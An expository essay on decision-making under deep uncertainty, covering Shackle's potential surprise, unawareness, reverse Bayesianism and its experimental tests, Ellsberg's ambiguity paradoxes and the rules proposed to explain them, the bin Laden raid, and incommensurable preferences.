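Shackle also used a catch-all, which he called the residual hypothesis. He thought this hypothesis could not work if people measured uncertainty by probability, so he replaced probability with potential surprise. The potential surprise of an outcome is how surprised a person thinks she would be if it happened while she still saw the world as she does now. Zero means she sees nothing to prevent it, and the top of the scale, say 10, means she thinks it impossible.

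Any number of rival outcomes can have a potential surprise of zero. The cook might give 0 to a good egg and 2 to a rotten one. If she then thinks of a hard-boiled egg, she can give it 6 without changing the other two numbers. In the formal version that Kwak describes in *A critical reinterpretation of Shacklean decision theory*, the potential surprise of "rotten or hard-boiled" is the lower of the two degrees, here 2, rather than their sum. The residual hypothesis can have its own degree, which the cook can revise without changing the others.

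Derbyshire, who wants risk analysts to adopt the theory, describes a decision in five steps, using the example of an entrepreneur considering a $5,000 investment.

1. She imagines the outcomes that might follow from each investment open to her.
2. She gives each outcome a degree of potential surprise.
3. She estimates the gain or loss it would bring.
4. For each investment, she finds the one gain and the one loss that most hold her attention. A large gain attracts attention, but less so if it is hard to believe. In the example, the gain is $25,000 with a potential surprise of about 4, and the loss is $10,000 with a potential surprise of about 3.
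5. She compares these pairs across the investments and takes the one whose balance of gain and loss appeals to her most.

The entrepreneur never calculates an average. Shackle was mainly concerned with decisions that people cannot repeat because making them changes the circumstances. An insurer with thousands of similar policies can let good and bad years offset each other, but the entrepreneur will open this business only once, and her competitors' responses will change the market she enters.

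Kwak reports that the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen complained early on that the theory was not rigorous enough. Donald Katzner largely answered this complaint by later putting the theory into mathematical form. But the rule for choosing has a defect that better mathematics does not remove. Suppose two businesses have the same best and worst focus outcomes, and one would earn $5,000 more in some middling scenario and the same in all others. That business is plainly better, but the entrepreneur ignores the difference because it does not affect either outcome she focuses on. An expected-utility maximiser would prefer that business if the scenario had any probability above zero.

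Shackle's theory also leaves open how strongly size and surprise affect attention, and how a person trades gains against losses. Derbyshire argues that the theory might have led the British government to impose a strict quarantine as soon as Covid-19 arrived in early 2020, instead of modelling the epidemic first. A minister using Shackle's method would have considered the worst plausible outcome of waiting and the worst plausible outcome of a quarantine, including the damage to the economy, but the method does not settle which should have worried the minister more. Derbyshire acknowledges that Shackle never dealt directly with outcomes measured in different units, such as deaths and lost output.

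The residual hypothesis plays almost no part in the decision. With potential surprise, the entrepreneur does not have to decide how much probability to set aside for it, but she still cannot say what she would gain or lose if it came true. It therefore cannot be either of the two outcomes she focuses on, and she compares only what she has imagined. Shackle's scale makes it easier to add a possibility later, but it does not help the cook until she thinks of the hard-boiled egg.

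### Why ordinary states cannot represent unawareness

Economists normally represent ignorance with a set of states that the agent cannot tell apart. In 1998 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that this method cannot represent unawareness. Modellers therefore cannot keep the usual theory by assuming that they have the complete list of possibilities and the agent has partial knowledge of it.

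"Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness" (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) sets three conditions on unawareness. First, an agent who is unaware of an event does not know that it has happened, and does not know that she doesn't know. Second, she can never know that she is unaware of a particular event. Third, if she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of being unaware of it. The paper also makes a standard assumption of such models, that the agent knows whatever is true in every state.

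Now suppose the cook is unaware that an egg might be hard-boiled, and let F be the fact that she is unaware of this. By the last of the three conditions, she is also unaware of F, so she does not know F and does not know that she doesn't know it. But she can never know F, so "the cook does not know F" is true in every state. Agents in a standard model know whatever is true in every state, so the cook does know that she doesn't know F. This is a contradiction, so an agent in such a model must be aware of everything.

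Dropping the added assumption does not help much. If the agent still knows whatever follows from what she knows, then being unaware of even one event means she knows nothing. A model of unawareness therefore needs some other structure, and a natural choice is to give the agent a shorter list of possibilities than the modeller's and let her list grow.

### Keeping the old ratios

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed a theory of how beliefs should change when the list of possibilities grows. They build states out of acts and consequences. For example, a student choosing between two graduate schools might think that either could lead to a job at a research university or at a teaching college. Each state matches each school with the job it would lead to, so there are 2² = 4 states. When she realises that either school might also lead to a job in the private sector, there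 are 3² = 9.

Their central rule is that the discovery should not change the relative probabilities of the old states. If π₀ stands for her probabilities before the discovery and π₁ for those after it, then for any two old states s and s′,

π₁(s) / π₁(s′) = π₀(s) / π₀(s′).

Under reverse Bayesianism, someone who thinks of a new possibility keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. Suppose she gives 0.6 to one possibility and 0.4 to another, then thinks of a third and gives it 0.2. She divides the remaining 0.8 in the old proportions, so the first possibility gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the second gets 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The first is still one and a half times as likely as the second. Ordinary Bayesian updating also keeps the ratios among the remaining possibilities when one is ruled out, so if she later rules out the third, she divides both numbers by 0.8 and returns to 0.6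 and 0.4.

The rule does not determine the 0.2. It would also allow her to give the new possibility 0.9 and the old ones 0.06 and 0.04. In *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) note that the rule leaves the revised probabilities partly open, and they propose a further assumption to narrow them down.

In some cases keeping the ratio is clearly right. Becker and colleagues describe an urn with 50 black and 50 white marbles to which someone unexpectedly adds red ones. However many red marbles go in, black and white remain equally likely. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson ask whether such a principle holds for growing awareness in general. They conclude that the ratio rule is "not generally fitting", as a summary from Stockholm University puts it, and defend a more restricted one.

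The cook's example shows how the ratio can change. She finds the sixth egg set apart from the others. She had thought it 90 per cent likely to be good, but people in her house set apart 27 per cent of rotten eggs and, as far as she knows, only 2 per cent of good ones. The odds of rotten to good are therefore 0.1 × 0.27 to 0.9 × 0.02, or 0.027 to 0.018, which makes the egg 60 per cent likely to be rotten. Then she realises that her husband may have checked the egg and saved it for his breakfast, which she had never considered. She now thinks that 6 per cent of good eggs might be set apart. The odds become 0.027 to 0.054, and the egg is only one-third likely to be rotten. She has seen nothing new, but she has thought of another reason why a good egg might be set apart, so she can't keep the old ratio of 0.6 to 0.4.

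A defender can restrict the rule to discoveries that don't bear on the old possibilities, as with the red marbles. The agent must then judge whether a discovery bears on them, and the rule doesn't help her do this. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani by splitting the process into two steps, in which the agent first revises what she is aware of and then extends her beliefs to the new possibilities. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some of the old states. Schipper (2025) shows that an agent with slight doubts about her original probabilities may replace them after a discovery, and so appear to break the rule even though she applies it to every set of probabilities she was considering.

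### What people do after a surprise

Becker and colleagues tested the rule on 344 students in Germany. A helper drew 20 balls from an urn, replacing each one, while the others watched. Of the urn's 60 balls, 24 carried a prize of 80 tokens and 36 a prize of 190, but the students did not know these numbers. They estimated the probability of each prize and earned more, on average, for stating their true beliefs. The experimenters then added 15 balls from a second urn, which carried a new prize of either 15 tokens or 375, and the students estimated the probabilities again. The true proportions of the two original prizes had fallen from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.32 and 0.48.

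The students lowered their estimates by an average of 8 to 10 percentage points for the 80-token prize and 11 to 14 for the 190-token prize, depending on the group. Only about a fifth kept the ratio between the two estimates exactly constant, but most of the changes were small. The ratio did not shift significantly in three of the four groups. In the fourth, 61 students moved it one way and 29 the other. In every group, a Bayesian analysis favoured no change in the ratio, by factors of 6 to 16.

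The experiment also showed that people set aside little probability for the unknown. The students' estimates did not have to add up to 100 per cent, so any shortfall would have been the probability of some other prize. Of the 193 students warned that new kinds of ball might be added, only six left a shortfall before the surprise, and 27 did so afterwards. Yet before the surprise, the warned students wanted about 135 tokens to sell a draw from the urn, against 110 for the others. The researchers interpret this as hope about the unknown, but caution that asking for selling prices tends to raise the value people put on uncertain gambles.

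In a second experiment, 174 people drew marbles one at a time from virtual urns and, after each draw, estimated how many marbles had colours they had not yet seen. Asking directly made a difference, as about a third still expected a new colour after 30 draws. Again the ratios between known colours did not shift significantly when a new one appeared, but many participants had left their estimates unchanged, perhaps because a button let them re-enter the previous figures. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2023), a later presentation of both experiments, adds that the estimate for unseen colours grew when a new colour split it into parts, the same bias as with the delays.

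Someone who never reconsiders the old possibilities also keeps the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, so these results cannot fully separate reverse Bayesianism from inertia. For this reason, Becker (2023), in *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, registered a follow-up in which 241 participants drew from urns, knowing that the contents might change partway through. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025), in *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, report that people keep the old ratios when the new world contains parts of the old one, but eventually overhaul their beliefs if a change of regime is possible. People therefore seem to use the ratio rule roughly where it is justified. However, all these surprises were new numbers or colours in an urn, which participants could add to their list of possibilities without needing a new idea.

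### Where new possibilities come from

Reverse Bayesianism applies only after the agent has become aware of a new possibility. The student has already thought of the private sector, and Becker's participants saw the second urn arrive. The theory does not explain how anyone thinks of a possibility before encountering it, when doing so would be most useful.

The list of possible acts can also be incomplete. Derbyshire discusses a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and that can either hit the people on a crossing or hit a wall and kill its passengers. An algorithm that maximises expected utility over these two options will find the less bad one, but a person with enough time would look for a third. Shackle considered inventing new options central to choice, and said in private letters that the scenario planning at Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s and 1980s was his theory in practice.

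Some evidence suggests that the wording of a question affects what people come up with. In a randomised trial by Derbyshire and colleagues, participants in a planning exercise gave more extreme values when the researchers asked for surprising ones than when they asked for values that were "extreme, yet still probable". Derbyshire does not claim that the trial directly tests Shackle's theory. The participants were also widening the ranges of values for factors already in front of them, which is easier than thinking of a new factor.

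An agent must also decide how long to keep looking for possibilities it has missed. The cook could spend another minute wondering what else might be wrong with the egg. To maximise expected utility, she would have to weigh the lost minute against the value of what she might think of. To calculate that value, she would need probabilities and utilities for ideas she has not had yet.

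## When there are no agreed probabilities

A cook who finds an egg under a hedge knows that it is either good or rotten, but has no basis for giving either a probability. Savage's followers still expected her bets to reveal one. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg answered them with simple bets on which many thoughtful people make choices that no probabilities can explain.

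### Ellsberg's urns

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. You choose between tickets I and II and then, separately, between tickets III and IV.

| Ticket | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I: red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II: black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III: red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
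| IV: black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people take ticket I and ticket IV. Let r, b and y be a person's probabilities for red, black and yellow, and give $100 a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0. The expected utilities of tickets I to IV are then r, b, r + y and b + y. Preferring I to II implies r > b, while preferring IV to III implies b + y > r + y, and so b > r. Red would have to be both more likely and less likely than black. Dislike of risk does not explain the pattern either, because with only two prizes even a very cautious expected-utility maximiser prefers the ticket with the better chance of $100.

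The choices break Savage's sure-thing principle. Tickets I and II pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do III and IV, so the yellow column should make no difference to either choice. Without that column, III is the same ticket as I, and IV the same as II. People seem to prefer knowing how many balls will win. Ticket I has exactly 30 winning balls and ticket IV exactly 60, whereas ticket II could have any number from 0 to 60 and ticket III any number from 30 to 90.

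Ellsberg's other example has two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but whichever colour they bet on, they would rather draw from the first urn. Ellsberg later discovered that Knight had described the same comparison forty years before, but Knight thought that a man who did not know the proportions would have to act as if the chances were equal. If that were so, Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty would make no difference to how people bet.

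Ellsberg tried his examples informally on some leading theorists of the day. Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms. Jacob Marschak, who had stated the independence axiom in 1950, cheerfully violated them. Savage violated them too, though less cheerfully, and when Ellsberg last asked him, he wanted to persist in choices that broke his own postulate. He had responded differently to Allais's lottery problem, deciding on reflection that he had made a mistake.

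Ellsberg proposed that people consider how much they might win, how likely they think it is, and how far they can trust that estimate of likelihood. Their trust depends on what he called the ambiguity of their information, which is determined by how much information there is, how reliable it is and whether it conflicts. A person could think black as likely as red and still prefer the red ticket, because she has counted the red balls and only guessed the number of black ones.

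### How people bet

Camerer and Weber (1992), in *Recent Developments in Modeling Preferences*, reviewed the controlled experiments that followed Ellsberg's informal conversations. In the best known, from 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested Savage's hope that people would correct themselves once they understood his sure-thing principle. They showed the three-colour problem to 49 students. Before choosing, the students read one statement explaining the principle and another explaining why one might avoid the unknown proportion. Most found the second more compelling, and 80 per cent then made choices that broke the principle. Another team got the same result in 1986 with slightly different arguments.

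The students may have read a weak argument for the axiom. Camerer and Weber point out that a more forceful one might have persuaded more of them, but might also have made them feel they were expected to agree. But in an earlier study, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave 35 business executives three Ellsberg problems, and only 10 per cent showed the pattern, although almost half avoided investing in countries for which they had no historical record. Written arguments did not change their choices either. People seem to keep their first view of these problems, whichever it is.

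Across the studies, people usually avoid ambiguity when the chance of winning is moderate, but many do not. In a French experiment of 1985, people put a value on a 50–50 chance of winning 10 francs and on an unknown chance of winning the same amount. Fifty-nine per cent valued the known chance more, 35 per cent were indifferent and 6 per cent valued the unknown chance more. When people stood to lose 10 francs instead, 25 per cent avoided ambiguity and 33 per cent sought it.

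Some people pay a good deal to avoid ambiguity. Selwyn Becker and Fred Brownson (1964) selected the ambiguity-averse people in their sample, about half, and offered them draws for a $1 prize. These people gave up on average 72 per cent of the draw's expected value, about 36 cents, to have an urn with exactly 50 red balls out of 100 instead of one with anything from 0 to 100. They gave up 28 per cent to avoid an urn with between 40 and 60 red balls. Later experiments mostly found premiums of 10 to 20 per cent. In one of them, 15 of 19 people made Ellsberg's choices in the three-colour problem, but only six still did after the experimenters lowered the known chance of red from a third to a quarter.

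When the chance of winning is small, people sometimes prefer the ambiguous bet, which may be more consistent with expected-utility theory than it looks. Chip Heath and Tversky told people that a probability was "around .01" and asked whether it was above, below or exactly .01. Three-quarters said it was above. For anyone who believes that, the ambiguous bet has the higher expected utility.

Heath and Tversky also found that people do not avoid ambiguity everywhere. They asked people to judge the probability of various events, then let them bet either on the event or on a chance device with the probability they had given. People who knew a lot about football preferred to bet on football, while people who knew little preferred the device. The football bets had no known odds for either group, so the second group seems to have been put off by their own ignorance. Embarrassment may be part of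 the reason, because in another experiment people avoided the unknown urn more strongly when others would watch the draw and see what the urn contained.

### Is it a mistake with two-stage chances?

Another explanation is that people cannot combine chances that come in two stages. Suppose an experimenter draws a number from 0 to 10 out of a bag, puts that many red balls into an urn and fills it up to ten with black ones. This is a compound lottery. The overall chance of drawing red is one half, the same as from an urn with five balls of each colour. Someone who values the two urns equally is said to reduce the compound lottery. If people dislike the two-stage urn, whose odds they could work out, then their dislike of Ellsberg's urn might come from the same failure.

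*Ellsberg Revisited* (Halevy, 2007) extended Ellsberg's experiment to include compound lotteries and found that people's attitudes to these lotteries and to ambiguity were tightly linked. One group worked out the overall probabilities in the compound lotteries and did not care about ambiguity, as expected-utility theory requires. Two other groups departed from the theory on both counts, each in a way that matched a different alternative theory. These results suggest that people who can work out the overall probabilities would hardly ever show Ellsberg's pattern.

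A later test, *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity*, found a much weaker link. Most people who were neutral towards ambiguity failed to reduce compound lotteries, and almost a quarter of the people who did reduce them were not neutral towards ambiguity. All of this second group were among the more quantitatively sophisticated participants, so it is hard to attribute their choices to poor arithmetic.

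The two kinds of uncertainty also differ in whether anyone supplies the first-stage probabilities. In *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), an experiment with students and policy makers, most people reduced the compound lotteries when the stated probabilities were simple enough. The link with ambiguity was much stronger when people had to judge the extra layer of uncertainty for themselves than when the experimenter gave them its probabilities. So miscalculation probably accounts for some ambiguity aversion, but the evidence does not support attributing all of it to error.

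### Three rules for a set of probabilities

If Ellsberg's choices are not slips, some other rule might describe them. A rule that looks only at the prizes will not do. Every ticket pays $0 at worst and $100 at best, so a person who judged tickets by their worst result would be indifferent among all four. Ellsberg noticed that people facing his urn are not completely ignorant. They know that a third of the balls are red, and so they can narrow the possible distributions down to

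(red, black, yellow) = (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ), with λ between 0 and 2/3.

The idea of working with a range of probabilities predates the urn example. Zappia traces it to Keynes's non-numerical probabilities, for which the mathematician Bernard Koopman supplied axioms in 1940. But Savage's theory had no equally rigorous competitor until the 1980s, when economists began to derive rules for sets of probabilities from conditions on preferences, as Savage had done for single probabilities. *Decision theory under uncertainty* (Etner, Jeleva and Tallon, 2009) surveys the large literature that resulted. Three rules from that literature show the main options.

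The first is maxmin expected utility, from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989). The agent has a set C of probability distributions and values an act by its lowest expected utility over the set:

V(f) = min over p in C of Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s)).

If utility equals dollars and C contains every possible composition of the urn, ticket I is worth 33.3 whatever λ is. Ticket II is worth 100λ, which falls to 0 if there are no black balls. Ticket III falls to 33.3 if there are no yellow balls, and ticket IV is always worth 66.7. The rule therefore picks I over II, by 33.3 to 0, and IV over III, by 66.7 to 33.3. It avoids the contradiction by using different worst cases for tickets II and III, judging II as if all 60 unknown balls were yellow and III as if they were all black.

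When the set is this wide, the rule is extremely pessimistic. If the black ticket paid a million dollars and the red ticket one dollar, the agent would still take the red one, because the black ticket's lowest expected value is zero. But Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem derives the set from the agent's preferences, as Savage derived his single probability measure, so the set need not contain every possibility. Someone who considers only compositions with 20 to 40 black balls values ticket II at 22.2 and ticket III at 55.6. She still makes Ellsberg's choices, but she would choose the million-dollar ticket.

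Ellsberg's own rule softened the pessimism in another way. An act's value was a weighted average of its expected utility on the agent's best estimate and its lowest expected utility. The more she trusted her estimate, the more weight it received. If her best estimate is 30 black balls and she gives that estimate a weight of a quarter, ticket II is worth ¼ × 33.3 + ¾ × 0, or 8.3.

The smooth model, from Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji (2005), does without worst cases. The agent gives each distribution p a weight μ(p), which expresses how likely she thinks it is to be the right one. She works out an act's expected utility under each distribution, puts each result through a function φ and averages:

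V(f) = Σₚ μ(p) · φ( Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s)) ).

If φ is a straight line, the two stages reduce to ordinary expected utility. If φ flattens out as it rises, good results under one distribution do not fully make up for bad results under another, and the agent avoids ambiguity. Suppose she thinks the 60 balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow, and let φ be the square root. Ticket II is worth 66.7 in the first case and 0 in the second. The square roots are 8.16 and 0, which average 4.08, and 4.08 squared is 16.7. She therefore values ticket II the same as a ticket with a known expected value of 16.7. The table compares the two rules, with the smooth model's values converted back to dollars in this way.

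| Ticket | All 60 black | All 60 yellow | Maxmin | Smooth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I: red | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| II: black | 66.7 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| III: red or yellow | 33.3 | 100 | 33.3 | 62.2 |
| IV: black or yellow | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The smooth model separates what an agent believes (μ) from how much ambiguity bothers her (φ), while maxmin combines the two in the choice of C. But the smooth model requires her to have precise weights. Camerer and Weber mention an old objection to any such second layer of probabilities. A person who can't say how likely black is may be no better at saying how likely each composition is, and a third layer to cover her doubts about the second would have the same problem. Experimental evidence indicates that the layers differ in practice. In a 1976 study, people valued bets on an urn with five red and five blue chips, an urn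 whose number of red chips was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and an urn of unknown composition. They valued the unknown urn less than either of the others, including the one with known weights for every composition.

Truman Bewley proposed the third rule in 1986. An agent prefers f to g only if f has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the set:

f ≻ g exactly when Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s)) > Σₛ p(s) · u(g(s)) for every p in C.

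When the distributions disagree, the agent has no preference. The expected value of ticket I (red) minus that of ticket II (black) is 33.3 − 100λ, which runs from +33.3 to −33.3 as the number of black balls rises from 0 to 60, so the rule does not rank I against II. The expected value of III minus that of IV is the same, so the rule does not rank those two either. It does rank IV above I, because IV has 60 winning balls and I has 30, whatever the urn's composition.

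An agent with gaps in her preferences still has to act, so Bewley added a rule that she keeps what she has unless an alternative is better under every distribution. If she holds a red or a black ticket, she will not swap it for one of the other colour, and she will not give up a black ticket even for a red one and $10. The rule allows Ellsberg's choices but does not predict them.

Maxmin and Bewley's rule use the same set of distributions but violate different axioms. Maxmin ranks every pair of acts, so it satisfies completeness, but it violates the sure-thing principle because a change in the yellow column can change which composition is worst. Bewley's rule compares two acts under one distribution at a time, so any payoffs they share cancel out and the rule satisfies the sure-thing principle, but it violates completeness.

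### Does reason require a single probability?

A rule can describe people's choices even if those choices are unreasonable. According to Ellsberg, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa felt drawn to the usual choices and guilty about them. Raiffa published an argument against them in the same year. Suppose you prefer I to II and IV to III, and someone offers you two packages that depend on the toss of a fair coin. Package A gives you ticket I on heads and ticket IV on tails. Package B gives you ticket II on heads and ticket III on tails. You prefer A's ticket however the coin lands, so you should prefer A.

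If the ball is red, package A pays on heads and package B pays on tails. If it is black, A pays on tails and B on heads. If it is yellow, both pay on tails. Each package therefore offers a 50 per cent chance of $100 whatever the colour, so there is no reason to prefer either.

Maxmin gives both packages a value of 50, so they are equally good under the rule, but the step from the tickets to the packages does not hold. Tickets II and III are both ambiguous, but their ambiguities offset each other because black balls help one and yellow balls help the other. Gilboa and Schmeidler made this effect an axiom: if an agent is indifferent between two acts, tossing a coin to choose between them is never worse than either. Their defence is coherent, but an agent who has accepted package B as no worse than A will wish she had A's ticket as soon as the coin lands.

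Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, made consequences of this sort their main argument. They held that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists consider absurd, such as sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs and aversion to information, since news can make an agent abandon a plan she initially preferred. The urn shows how past purchases can matter. Suppose someone has already bought a ticket that pays $100 on yellow, and may now add a free ticket on either red or black. Adding red turns her holding into ticket III, and adding black turns it into ticket IV, so she adds black. Without the yellow ticket she would have chosen red, even though the yellow ticket pays the same whichever one she adds.

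A defender can reply that the yellow ticket matters because someone who also holds a black ticket no longer depends on the unknown proportion. People buy insurance for similar reasons. But home insurance pays out when the owner's house burns down and she needs the money more. The urn always pays $100 or nothing, and the second ticket only removes the uncertainty about the chance of winning.

In the published version, *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggested the explanation they preferred for the choices, that people learn rules that serve them well in real life, where others may manipulate the odds, and then misapply them in experiments. This fits the finding that people prefer to bet on subjects they know. It also fits an experiment in which people avoided the unknown urn even though they said that nobody could have rigged it against them, since people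 can follow a rule out of habit even when they don't believe the reason for it applies. It fits less well with the responses of Slovic and Tversky's students, most of whom still found the other statement more compelling after reading the case for the axiom.

Gilboa and Schmeidler, with Andrew Postlewaite, defended the opposite view in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009). They argued that when an agent has no information, her choice of a prior (the probabilities she starts with) is arbitrary, and it can be more rational to admit that she has no basis for one than to pretend that she does. On their account, rationality requires both that her choices cohere with one another and that she can justify them, and sometimes she has to sacrifice some of one for the other. An agent who satisfies Savage's axioms has met only the first requirement, since the axioms allow her to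 give black a probability of 0.6 or 0.06 without justifying either.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein granted much of this. Their *Rejoinder* (2009) credits Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler with exposing weaknesses in the foundations of economics, because the Bayesian method does not explain what makes a belief reasonable or how agents should form one. But a set of probabilities explains neither. An agent who can't justify any particular number of black balls may find it just as hard to justify a range of 20 to 40 over one of 10 to 50.

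A Bayesian can also account for some of the difference between good and poor evidence without giving up single probabilities. Camerer and Weber describe two coins. You have tossed the first thousands of times and found it fair, and the second only twice, getting one head and one tail. If you give heads a probability of 1/2 for both coins, expected-utility theory requires you to be indifferent between a single bet on each. But if you began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, five more heads in a row would raise your probability for the second coin to 7/9 and hardly change it for the first. The prior reflects how well founded your estimate is, but this affects only how quickly you change your mind and how much you should pay for more information.

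In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agreed with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that existing theories had failed to show that Ellsberg's choices were rational responses to ambiguity, but he did not accept that consistency should decide the debate. He thought a rational agent should aim for robustness, meaning choices that hold up across the probabilities she takes seriously, rather than avoid ambiguity for its own sake. What counts as robust depends on which options are available, so such an agent may legitimately break the usual consistency conditions.

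The argument against using a set of probabilities is strongest for the urns, where a symmetrical guess is easy to make and mistakes cost little. There is no reason to favour black over yellow, so the obvious prior is a third for each colour, and anyone who adopts it avoids all the oddities above. Outside the laboratory, there is often no such symmetry.

### The bin Laden raid

In the spring of 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to send special forces into a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, 2015) reports that his advisers' estimates of the probability that bin Laden was there ranged from 30 or 40 per cent to 95 per cent. Obama found the discussion confusing. Kay and the economist Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, open their book *Radical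 Uncertainty* (2020) with this case, which they regard as a misuse of probabilistic reasoning. Obama did not know whether bin Laden was there, and in their view the estimates obscured this without helping him decide.

Whether the disagreement mattered depends on the stakes. Let staying out have a utility of 0, a raid that finds bin Laden 10 and a raid on the wrong house −4. Even at the lowest estimate, 30 per cent, the raid is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 = 0.2, so it is the better choice on every adviser's estimate and Obama could have ignored the disagreement. If a raid on the wrong house instead has a utility of −10, the raid is worth −4 on the lowest estimate and 9 on the highest. Under maxmin he should then stay out, and Bewley's rule does not rank the options. Anyone who wants to choose by expected utility has to settle on one probability, and the raid is the better choice only if that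 probability is above 50 per cent.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argued that one can always condense such a range into a single estimate. An adviser's confidence is then worth reporting separately, to show how far the estimate might move if more intelligence came in. The two coins illustrated the same point. It had a practical use in Abbottabad, where waiting for better evidence was an option.

Kay rejects the demand for a number because he thinks rational people do not act on prior probabilities when they know little and others may know more. He quotes a gambler's advice from *Guys and Dolls* to refuse when a stranger with a sealed pack of cards offers to bet that the jack of spades will jump out and squirt cider in your ear. But an expected-utility maximiser would refuse too, because the stranger's eagerness to bet is good evidence that he can do the trick. Obama also could not refuse to bet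 in the way someone in a casino can. If he did nothing and bin Laden was there, the United States would lose its chance of catching him.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman and several co-authors, among them the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, tested whether numbers of this kind contain any information. They rounded 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics to coarser values, such as those matching the verbal categories intelligence analysts use, and checked whether the forecasts became less accurate. If the difference between 70 and 80 per cent were false precision, rounding it away should not reduce accuracy.

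The test can be illustrated with a common measure of accuracy, the squared distance between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose 70 per cent of the events to which a forecaster gives 0.7 do occur. Her average score on them is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If someone rounds her forecasts up to 0.8, the average rises to 0.7 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.22, because the rounding has discarded information she had. In the tournament data, coarser forecasts were consistently less accurate, and this did not depend on extreme probabilities, on questions about the near future or on the choice of scoring rule.

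These results count against the claim that a precise probability for a one-off political event is meaningless. But the benefit of precision appears only as an average over many questions, so the results do not show that any particular adviser's number was a good one. They also do not settle the normative dispute, because a forecaster may give informative numbers and still want to know how a decision would fare if those numbers were wrong.

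Kay objects that forecasting tournaments change the question. To get a forecast he can score, Tetlock asks when American airport security will next screen 2.3 million travellers a day for three days in a row. Decision makers want answers to vaguer questions, such as whether to send in the special forces. Kay is right that no tournament could score an answer to that question. Even the raid's success does not show that Obama's decision was right, since he may have been lucky, just as Jimmy Carter may have been unlucky when his attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran failed. But Obama's advisers were answering a question of Tetlock's kind, because whether bin Laden was living in the compound had a yes-or-no answer.

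Kay's argument is much stronger when applied to the possible consequences of a raid. Maxmin, the smooth model and Bewley's rule all allow the agent to be unsure of her probabilities, but each averages over a list of states she already has. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, every distribution in the set gives a green ball a probability of zero. Obama could have widened his range for bin Laden's presence until it ran from 0 to 100 per cent, but the table would still have omitted any consequence of landing helicopters in Pakistan that his advisers had failed to think of.

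## When preferences are missing or still being formed

Even the rules that use a set of probabilities give each outcome a single utility. The cook knows how much she wants a six-egg omelette, but people facing larger decisions often know less about what they want. Someone may be unable to rank two careers, may form a preference only when asked to choose, or may expect the choice itself to change their tastes. In each case, the person lacks the complete utility function that the theory starts from.

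### Two careers and a small raise

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and to whom neither career seems better. If she were indifferent between them, an extra $1,000 a year for practising law should make her choose the law. She would prefer the law with the raise to the law without it, so by transitivity she would also prefer it to music. But the raise may well leave her as undecided as before, in which case she was not indifferent between the original careers.

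The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. The entry traces the small-improvement argument, as applied to preferences, to a 1958 discussion by R. Duncan Luce, who credited it to Howard Raiffa. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) extends the idea to artificial agents and uses the small-improvement test to tell incommensurability from indifference.

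Some philosophers reject the conclusion. The person may have a ranking but not know enough about the two lives to recognise it. Or "better" may be vague, as "bald" is, so that one career is better than, worse than or exactly as good as the other, but it is indeterminate which. John Broome defends a view of this kind. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues instead that the careers could stand in a fourth relation, "on a par". These disagreements matter less for a model of choice than for a theory of value. If the comparison is vague, or the careers are on a par, there is still no single utility function to maximise. Only the first reply would preserve the standard theory, and it assumes that a ranking exists before anyone has found it.

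We can represent gaps in a person's preferences with a set of utility functions instead of a single function. Suppose she can see her life in two ways, represented by u₁ and u₂, and that an extra $1,000 a year adds 0.1 to her utility under either.

| Option | u₁ | u₂ | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Law with $1,000 more | 5.1 | 8.1 | 6.6 |
| Music | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |

She prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. The raise is better on both functions, but they rank law and music differently with or without it. Law would have to pay $20,000 more to be at least as good as music on u₁, and music would become the better option if law paid $20,000 less. She has no preference when law's pay is between those two points.

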